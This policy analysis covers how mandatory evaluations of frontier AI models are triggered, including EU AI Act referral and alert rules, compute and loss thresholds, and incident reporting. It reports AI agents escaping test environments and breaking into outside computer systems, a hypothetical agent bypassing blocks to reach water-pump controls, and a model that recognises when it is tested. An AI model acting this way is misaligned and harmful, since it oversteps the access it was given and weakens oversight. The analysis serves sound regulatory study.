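# Triggering mandatory evaluations of frontier AI: who may refer a system, and how capture and deadlock are prevented

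## What it means to trigger a mandatory evaluation

A mandatory evaluation of an AI system is a test that a public authority can order whether or not the company that built the system agrees. The trigger for a test can be an event that lawmakers fixed in advance, such as a model growing past a certain size or causing an accident, or it can be a decision by people who have the right to ask for a test. A referral is a trigger of the second kind. It is a formal request to evaluate one particular system, made by a body with the legal right to make it. The body that makes the request is the referring body, and the authority that receives it and then decides on the evaluation or carries it out is the receiving body.

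The European Union's AI Act includes a power to order evaluations, while the United States and Britain have so far relied mostly on developers' consent.

### Models, evaluations and audits

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that can write, program and operate a computer, with capabilities at or near the highest anyone has reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on broad tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, as better ones appear. The companies that build these models are called developers here and providers in EU law.

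An evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. An audit is a broader, independent check of a developer's models, practices and claims against a standard, and it may include evaluations. Audits can follow a regular schedule, without any suspicion of a problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A referral usually starts from a concern about one model, so an evaluation is the natural response.

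In July 2026, two leading American developers reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had gained access to outside organisations' computer systems during testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed one incident on 21 July. Anthropic disclosed three more on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing its old test records. The earliest of these three incidents dated to April.

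### Access that a developer grants and access that the law compels

Evaluators can work through the interface that ordinary customers use, or they can examine the source code, the internal records and the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). Companies are reluctant to give outsiders this deeper access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute this to concerns about trade secrets and private data, and point out that a determined outsider can copy some of what a model can do even through the customer interface.

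Developers now grant more access than they used to. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first time an outside evaluator examined a frontier developer's internal systems from inside the company. After OpenAI's disclosure, METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI. According to Goyal and colleagues, the terms were narrow: three researchers had six days to address seven questions agreed beforehand, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such work.

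When evaluation is voluntary, a developer can withhold access. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute pre-release access, although similar American organisations had it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that, days later, the company offered "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the events at OpenAI. Anthropic was therefore willing to be examined, but it chose the examiners. Tech Policy Press notes that CAISI, the American government's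 evaluation centre, also works through voluntary agreements. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators who need a developer's goodwill to see its next model have a reason to go easy on the present one.

Compelled access rests on a legal order. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, set a deadline and state the fine for refusal. *Article 101*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows requests to cover source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. As written, these rules allow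 far more access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.

### From suspicion to consequence

A referral does nothing by itself. It is one link in a chain:

1. **Notice.** Someone sees a sign that a system may be dangerous.
2. **Referral.** A body with the right to do so asks for an evaluation.
3. **Decision.** The receiving body decides whether to evaluate.
4. **Access.** Evaluators get what they need from the developer and run their tests.
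5. **Consequence.** Somebody acts on the result.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Tarn lends a water company an early version of a new agent for office work. An engineer at the company sees that the agent has twice bypassed a block meant to keep it away from the software that controls the pumps.

Notice fails if the engineer takes this for a glitch, or if only Tarn can see the logs. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the 2026 break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's three, which the affected organisations had not detected. It is slightly too strong for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face, the platform the agents broke into, had already detected and announced the intrusion, though only OpenAI could explain that its own models were responsible. California's reporting law did not force disclosure either. Goyal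 and colleagues note that its definition of a "critical safety incident" was too narrow to cover the case. Both companies did brief Europe's regulator, the Commission, before going public, officials told reporters in a story carried by The Indian Express.

The engineer at the water company can raise the alarm but has no right to refer a system for evaluation, so the warning must reach a body that does. In the EU this is a panel of independent scientists, whose formal, reasoned warning about a model is called a "qualified alert". A warning from a body without that legal standing obliges nobody to act, however prominent it is. In September 2026 a UN-backed scientific panel published a brief on the OpenAI incident and, as dpa-AFX reported, called for safeguards to adapt, but no authority had to open a file as a result.

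Tarn's case now reaches the receiving body, which does not have to act on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, "may" evaluate after consulting a board of member states. Tarn's lawyers also argue that the agent falls outside the law because it was a trial version, not yet on sale. Some lawyers have raised the same doubt about the 2026 break-ins. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on the question.

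The real case has moved slowly. The Commission convened its expert panel on 9 October and, on the panel's advice, sent both companies requests for information. On 4 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had still sent only requests for information, though people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings by January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Requesting information first is the usual order, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the basis for the office's other powers. But the AI Office has to exhaust that step only when it is checking whether a developer complies with the law. It can go straight to an evaluation when it investigates a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models).

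Evaluators with too little access can miss a problem without realizing it. If Tarn hands over only the version on sale, through the customer interface, the agent may behave perfectly and the evaluators will report that they found nothing. How much access they need depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's inner workings it could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the inner workings when the task was to measure whether a model treats two groups unequally. But seeing the inner workings was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. Both tests used small models that the researchers had built themselves, so the results are only a rough guide to frontier systems. They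 do suggest that a receiving body should be able to set the kind of access case by case, which the EU's rules allow.

Finally, the evaluators may confirm everything the engineer saw, but their report may go to an authority that can only publish it, or may arrive after forty other water companies have installed the agent.

### Referring, evaluating, sanctioning and halting

The process involves four powers, and one body need not hold them all. The power to refer lets a body bring a system to an authority's attention. The power to evaluate lets a body give testers access to the system. The power to sanction lets a body punish a developer for breaking a rule, including the rule that it must allow that access. The power to halt lets a body keep a model off the market or withdraw it from people who already use it.

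Under EU law, the scientific panel can issue alerts, the AI Office can evaluate models, and the Commission can fine developers. A separate provision, *Article 93* of the AI Act, covers restricting, withdrawing and recalling models. It also lets the Commission ask developers to reduce a risk, but only where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In urgent cases, the Commission's 2026 regulation lets it keep a model off the market as an interim measure without any evaluation, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

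If a referral leads only to an evaluation, the developer loses some staff time and some secrecy. If release must also stop until the evaluation ends, the developer can miss a product launch. The referring body then has something close to a power to halt release, so developers will fight over who sits on it. A low threshold for referral is much easier to defend when the later steps have their own thresholds.

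### Two ways to be wrong

A referring body can send a harmless system for evaluation or fail to refer a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues call the equivalent errors in deciding whom to audit false positives and false negatives. But an evaluation that finds nothing is not necessarily a mistake. The engineer's report about Tarn would justify a test even if the agent turned out to be sound, just as a doctor can be right to order a scan that comes back clear.

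A false positive burdens the developer first. Charnock and colleagues note that hosting evaluators takes staff away from other work, exposes intellectual property, and risks the discovery of something embarrassing that the evaluators were not looking for. Large companies can absorb this, but small ones may not be able to. Brundage and colleagues warn that a start-up without the capacity for even a light audit might drop a product altogether, in which case its would-be customers lose out too. False positives also put other people's safety at risk, because evaluators are scarce and a team that spends a month on a harmless model cannot spend that month on a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time on the safety of frontier AI.

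The harm from a false negative falls mostly on outsiders, such as the water company and its customers, or the organisations that the agents broke into in 2026. They had no say in whether anyone tested the models. Outsiders usually don't know beforehand that they will be harmed, so they cannot lobby for an evaluation. The developer knows what an evaluation would cost and has good reason to complain about it. Left to itself, a referring body will probably hear much more about its false positives than its false negatives, and lean towards referring too few systems.

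### Deadlock, capture and hostile use

An honest, functioning body can make those errors. A referring body can also fail as an institution, and the Tarn case can illustrate three ways this happens.

Suppose the body has nine members and needs six votes to refer a system. Five want an evaluation, but four think, in good faith, that two episodes at one water company are too little evidence. This is deadlock, in which the body fails to decide because nobody can assemble the required votes.

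Suppose that the members vote eight to one against. Several of them used to work for Tarn or hope to, and in five years the body has never referred a Tarn system, though it has referred smaller firms on weaker evidence. This is capture, in which a public body's decisions consistently favour the interests of those it should oversee, or of a member that controls it. Capture can occur without bribery or even bad faith.

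Alternatively, the body might refer Tarn at once because a government with a seat on it backs Tarn's main competitor and wants the launch delayed. This is hostile use, which means referring a rival in order to harm it. It can result from capture, but a single member with the right to refer alone could do it even if every other member is honest.

An outsider who sees only the result will struggle to tell deadlock from capture, because both leave Tarn untested. A published vote count reveals deadlock after one meeting, while capture shows only in a pattern over many cases. Hostile use is hard to judge for a different reason. A referral made for bad reasons can still be right, as with Tarn, whose agent did bypass the block.

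Accusations of this sort are already common. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence for that, since both companies had themselves disclosed the incidents. The US government, meanwhile, has declined to publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and Semafor reports that firms outside the briefings may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it. According to Nolan (2026), critics suspect that Washington is quietly deciding which firms get a head start. The secrecy does not show favouritism, but it prevents rivals from checking for it.

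The remedies also conflict. Letting five members refer a system instead of six would end the deadlock over Tarn, but a hostile government would then need one fewer vote to obtain a referral. Excluding the members with ties to Tarn would reduce its influence over the body, but if a referral still required six votes, excluding four of the nine members would leave too few to make one.

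## Automatic triggers: compute, capability and incident thresholds

Deadlock, capture and hostile use all involve a referring body, so an obvious remedy is to do without one. An automatic trigger requires an evaluation whenever a stated condition is met, for example when training a model took more than a certain amount of computing power. Nobody has to request the evaluation or vote on it.

The argument for such a rule has four premises:

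1. People can block an evaluation, or buy their way out of one, only if somebody decides whether it happens.
2. Under an automatic trigger nobody decides, because the evaluation follows from a fact.
3. Somebody with no stake in the answer can establish that fact.
4. The fact is a good sign of danger, so dangerous systems cross the line and most harmless ones do not.

If all of this holds, dangerous systems will be tested no matter how badly the authorities behave. The premise about blocking is nearly true by definition, although a developer can still obstruct an evaluation once it has begun. Whether the other premises hold depends on which fact lawmakers choose as the trigger. The main candidates are the compute used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and whether it has already caused an incident.

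### Compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^25 operations. Developers have to budget for compute before training starts, so they know roughly how much a model will use. Brundage and colleagues consider proxies like compute imperfect but appealing because they are easy to administer and predictable for companies.

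Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Crossing the threshold does not oblige the AI Office to evaluate the model, because its power to do so under Article 92 is discretionary.

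American rules set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. This figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and state law still uses it. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. It puts heavier duties, mostly to publish safety plans and reports, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold yet triggers a test by the state, but a legislature could change that by adding that the authority "shall" evaluate every model above it.

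In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gave outsiders a much better idea of whether such a rule would pick the right models. Most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A mandatory evaluation triggered at 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the year's releases from one of the leading developers.

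A threshold of 10^25 would do better, though how much better depends on what "far fewer" means. It would cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 and miss one trained with 8 × 10^24. The result also depends on which compute is counted. The AI Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic training data and for later fine-tuning, and SB 53 also counts later training. A company's published figure for a training run may leave some of this out, so a model could exceed the legal threshold even if the published figure is below it.

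The 10^26 threshold will probably become less useful over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a training run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. SB 53 would never cover such a developer, because the law applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

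Epoch AI, a research group, points out that different training techniques turn compute into capability at different rates. Brundage and colleagues treat early rules based on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Two other uses of compute have since become more important. One is reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. The other is the compute a model uses while it works on a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

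Low thresholds have the opposite problem. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about 100 times below the level of leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercuts that figure, because a frontier model under 10^26 is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The concern about smaller developers holds up better, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold with models that are by then ordinary. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient frontier models while capturing unremarkable ones. A revenue test like California's spares small firms but does not help capture the efficient frontier models.

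### Capability

A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

The calculation records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, at each point in a text it has not seen. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are 2.7 and 2.5.

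Pachocki points to the abilities that appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

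This is a proposal for a speed limit, but the same number could serve as a trigger, with every model below 0.70 going to the evaluators. This rule would have a great advantage over a list of dangerous skills, which can include only skills somebody has thought of. It would also work early, because developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, long before release. Acting early matters because the strongest models are often not on sale. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4.

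Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The main problem is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to make the point, with losses as OpenAI measured them and capability scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
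| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger at a loss of 0.89 would send GPT-4.5 for evaluation but not o3, which was much more capable. Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same thing in OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

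A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not how much more capable it might be. This matters less for a trigger than for a speed limit. A very low loss is reason enough to evaluate a model, though one with a higher loss may still deserve evaluation for other reasons. A rule could require testing when a model crosses a threshold on either loss or a benchmark index.

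A more serious objection is that developers could easily game a trigger based on loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product by changing how it winds down the last phase of pretraining, adding a second goal to the training, or letting the test text differ in format from the training text. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a bad figure would do a developer almost no commercial harm. To look weak on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about the one it has. Developers could also game the loss without intending to deceive, because engineers choosing between two equally good methods will tend to prefer the one that avoids the trigger.

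Kaplan also fears that a cap on loss would push developers towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. To support this, Anthropic published automated audit scores for four models that went through the later stages of training together. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising a test. The fear applies mainly to caps, though, because a trigger disrupts a developer's work for some weeks, which is a much weaker reason to redesign its training.

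Developers also have no common scale for loss yet. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the two figures can't be compared because each company used its own data and units. A legal threshold would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to choose that text and keep it secret. The choice would affect the results. Pachocki acknowledges that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would look worse on code than they really were because of their training data.

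*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A trigger can work without equal units, because it only has to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. It won't work if the measure ranks models in the wrong order, as loss does with GPT-4.5 and o3.

The threshold in the one-year rule by which Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems moves as the best systems improve. This saves lawmakers from updating a number, but the range of systems covered then depends on the speed of progress. If the best score rose from 150 to 180 over the past year, the rule covers every system above 150, but if it stayed at 180, the rule covers only the systems at 180. General scores also miss specialised systems, such as one trained on biological data that does badly on everything else. The paper suggests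 that a regime could add separate thresholds for particular dangers.

### Incidents

An incident trigger can be applied without predicting which models are dangerous, because something has already gone wrong. The law would define a serious incident, require the developer to report it by a deadline, and require an evaluation after every report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with reviews after serious incidents alongside regular audits.

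California has the first two parts of this, but an incident report does not automatically trigger an evaluation. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes death or injury from the loss of control of a frontier model, and harm from a catastrophic risk (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they have only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

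California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state's definition of a reportable incident was too narrow, so an automatic evaluation that depended on it would not have started.

A broader definition of an incident could trigger more evaluations than anyone can carry out. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one alleged episode in September, an agent escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours. A rule based on injury would not cover this episode, because nobody was hurt, while a rule based on any loss of control would require more than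 80 evaluations of a single company. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so the authority would soon have to choose which reports to follow up.

The same lawsuit shows how much an incident trigger depends on honest reporting. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the filing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The gap between 27 and 80 suggests that the count depends heavily on who is asking, though the allegations are unproven and the gap does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule or that all 80 were successful attacks. California also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. OpenAI told NPR that it has engaged constructively and that every major lab faces the problem (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

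If reporting an incident automatically triggered an evaluation, developers would have more reason to conceal incidents. Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical developer, expects an evaluation to cost it $5 million in staff time and delay. If the state would discover a hidden incident one time in five, concealment would save Tarn money on average unless the fine were above $25 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Getting caught could also bring lawsuits and damage Tarn's reputation, but an honest report can bring bad publicity too. A developer would spend least by monitoring its agents poorly, because it would then have little to report. NPR notes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

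Reports from other people help with this. SB 53 already lets any member of the public report an incident. In November an expert panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and shortening the 15-day deadline to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators who can report incidents themselves (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). But if anyone's report can start an evaluation, so can a competitor's. Somebody then has to sift the reports, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to applying SB 53, lists this among the choices California still has to make.

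### Where discretion comes back

Sifting reports requires the kind of decision that an automatic trigger was supposed to eliminate. Other steps in the process require such decisions too.

People set a threshold before they know every model it will catch, which makes favouritism harder than in a vote on a named company. Favouritism is still possible because each developer knows roughly where its own models stand, and a company that wins a favourable definition once does not need to win any later vote. Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a compute threshold of 10^25. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks attributes to the company a draft bill that uses that figure and argues that such a threshold gives well-funded laboratories an advantage. But this lower threshold would probably also cover many of Anthropic's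 own models that the current one does not, so the company's motive is unclear.

Measurement gives developers a second way to influence whether a trigger applies, because they hold the records. In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a court deciding whether a model had crossed a legal threshold would need more than that. Benchmark scores also depend on the test set-up. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one, and a model near a threshold could fall on either side depending on which set-up the rule required.

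Brundage and colleagues insist that any threshold must be open to change, since a metric that works today may fail in a year. Under SB 53, a state department can advise on who should be covered, but the Legislature must make any change, which is slow. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker but gives discretion to the body that enforces the rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that sorts developers by revenue and AI spending, drew the objection that the regulator could move the thresholds.

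Most rules allow exceptions. A developer above the EU threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Brundage and colleagues mention that technically knowledgeable regulators could reduce needless audits by granting rapid exemptions. That is sensible, but an official who can exempt a model can block its evaluation, so lobbyists would try to influence exemptions instead of the vote.

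People therefore still make decisions under an automatic trigger, but they decide on general rules instead of single cases, and outsiders can monitor general rules more easily. If a body can only grant exemptions from an automatic trigger, every evaluation goes ahead when that body is deadlocked, whereas a deadlocked referring body sends nothing to the evaluators.

### What an automatic trigger can replace

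An automatic trigger is therefore a good substitute for the vote on whether to give the largest and most capable models a first evaluation. Testing a model that has just set a record should not depend on a committee majority. The case for a trigger is stronger if the rule sets several thresholds and crossing any one is enough, because a developer that manipulates its model's loss or trains with unusual efficiency may still cross a benchmark threshold. Exemptions would need published reasons, and someone other than the developer would have to check the measurements.

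Automatic triggers are a poor substitute for judgement about risks they don't measure. Suppose that Tarn's agent took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. A threshold of 10^25 would cover it but one of 10^26 would not, and neither figure has anything to do with the pumps. The agent bypassed two blocks without hurting anyone, so this would not count as an incident under a definition based on injury. If the agent is below the compute threshold and ordinary on benchmarks, the only sign of danger is what the engineer saw, and someone has to be entitled to act on it. The AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

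## Expert alerts: the European Union's scientific panel

The EU's scientific panel on AI is the clearest working example of a body that can refer frontier models. Its 60 members are independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, and it can send the AI Office a formal warning, or alert, about a particular model. Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel, and Article 90 lets it issue alerts. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 to demand information, evaluate the model, and seek measures such as a recall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), or the panel regulation, sets the rules on votes, deadlines and independence.

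The panel is a referring body only because it can issue alerts. Most of its work is advice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel helps the AI Office classify models and develop tests for them, and it supports national authorities that ask for help. Individual members may also carry out evaluations for the Commission.

### From suspicion to a vote

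Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, the panel may issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet those conditions, but a smaller model can also meet them. If the European Commission agrees with an alert on the second ground, it can designate the model, and the developer then has extra duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

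Suspicion is a low standard, which suits a panel that cannot test a model until somebody gives it access. The requirements that the risk be "concrete" and "at Union level" are harder to meet. Two bypassed blocks probably make the risk from Tarn's agent concrete. But Tarn's lawyers would argue that a risk to one water company is not a risk at Union level, so it would help the panel to find out how many other utilities, in how many countries, were about to install the agent.

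An alert requires little paperwork. It must contain a contact at the developer, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant, including information the panel has gathered itself. Any member can start preparing an alert without permission.

Getting an alert adopted is harder, because at least a simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, which means 31 of 60. The majority is of all members, not just those who vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If only 40 members take part, more than three-quarters of them must support the alert. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover votes by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object before a deadline. It is unclear whether silence could count towards the 31.

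In the regulation's preamble, the Commission justifies the majority requirement by the implications an alert could have for the developer. That justification would be more convincing if an alert required anyone to test the model.

### What the AI Office has to do with an alert

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to take any measure under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

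The two weeks start when the office receives a "complete" alert. The office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives. Suppose the panel sends an alert about Tarn on 1 March, the office asks a question on 12 March, and the panel replies on 20 March. On a literal reading of the rule, the new deadline is 3 April, and the office could ask another question on 2 April. The regulation specifies no consequence if the office misses the deadline.

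Closing an alert is also easier than acting on one. The office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes a measure. The regulation does not require it to inform the Board or give the panel reasons when it closes an alert. This is odd, because the office must give reasons when it refuses much smaller requests, such as a national authority's request for an expert's help.

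Even if the office decides to act on an alert, the model may still go untested. A request for information under Article 91 counts as a measure, so the office can respond by sending the developer some questions, which may well be the sensible first step.

All of this follows from Article 90's wording that the Commission "may" exercise its powers after an alert. Recital 163, in the preamble to the AI Act, instead describes alerts that "trigger" follow-ups such as investigations, which sounds automatic. The article prevails where the two conflict, because recitals help courts to interpret EU law but have no binding force of their own. A court might use the recital against an AI Office that closed alerts without reading them, but could hardly use it to oblige the Commission to exercise its powers after every alert.

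An alert therefore requires the office's attention for two weeks. If the law already classes a model as posing systemic risk, an alert does not appear to give the Commission any new powers, since the Commission could already have asked questions or ordered an evaluation on its own initiative. The alert's main value is that it puts a reasoned warning on file, so the office cannot later claim it was unaware.

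### Getting evidence out of a developer

The panel needs facts to support an alert, and the developer usually holds most of them. The panel cannot demand documents itself, but it can ask the Commission to demand them.

A rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, must make the request with the backing of at least one third of the members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it is satisfied, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the formal request to the developer.

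Even after the office receives the documents, it can withhold them from the panel if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. Otherwise, once the rapporteur has declared how the documents will be used, the rapporteur and the contributors to the task (normally two) may read them for a limited time.

| | Information request | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | An appointed rapporteur | Any member |
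| Votes needed | 20 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| AI Office's deadline | Two weeks from a complete request | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Can the office say no? | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with no duty to give reasons |
| When the AI Board hears of it | In regular reports on all requests and decisions | Before any measure, but not on closure |

The lower threshold makes sense because members need information to judge whether an alert is justified, but two features of the procedure work against this.

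First, members can prepare alerts on their own initiative, but they cannot appoint themselves rapporteurs. The Commission does that in consultation with the panel's chair (another article of the regulation gives this task to the secretariat, which is also part of the Commission). A member who gets a tip from the engineer at the water company can start writing immediately, but must be appointed rapporteur before asking for Tarn's logs.

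The other difficulty is that only three people may read the documents but 31 must vote for the alert, so at least 28 of the votes have to come from members who have not seen them. Those members must trust a summary, and the three readers have to be careful how much they put in it. There is a good reason for the restriction, since letting sixty people read about the weaknesses of a frontier model's security would itself be a security risk. But a supervised reading room for members who are about to vote would cost little.

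The panel can also draw on other sources, such as hearings, research, press reports and developers' disclosures. It can hold a hearing if at least three members ask for one and the chair and secretariat agree, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions. In the summer of 2026 these sources would have given the panel plenty of information, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of their break-ins. They would be much less useful against a developer that disclosed nothing.

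### Independence from developers

During their two-year term, experts may not be employed by a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including circumstances of close family members, and keep the declaration up to date. The secretariat publishes the declarations with the experts' names and CVs.

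These rules are stricter than disclosure alone, but they leave gaps. A scientist who left Tarn the week before being appointed is eligible and may go back the week after the term ends. The ban applies to the expert's own contracts, so if Tarn funds the institute where the expert works, the declaration should reveal it, but the regulation does not automatically exclude the expert. A member with a small consulting contract could also argue that it is not one "which could affect their independence".

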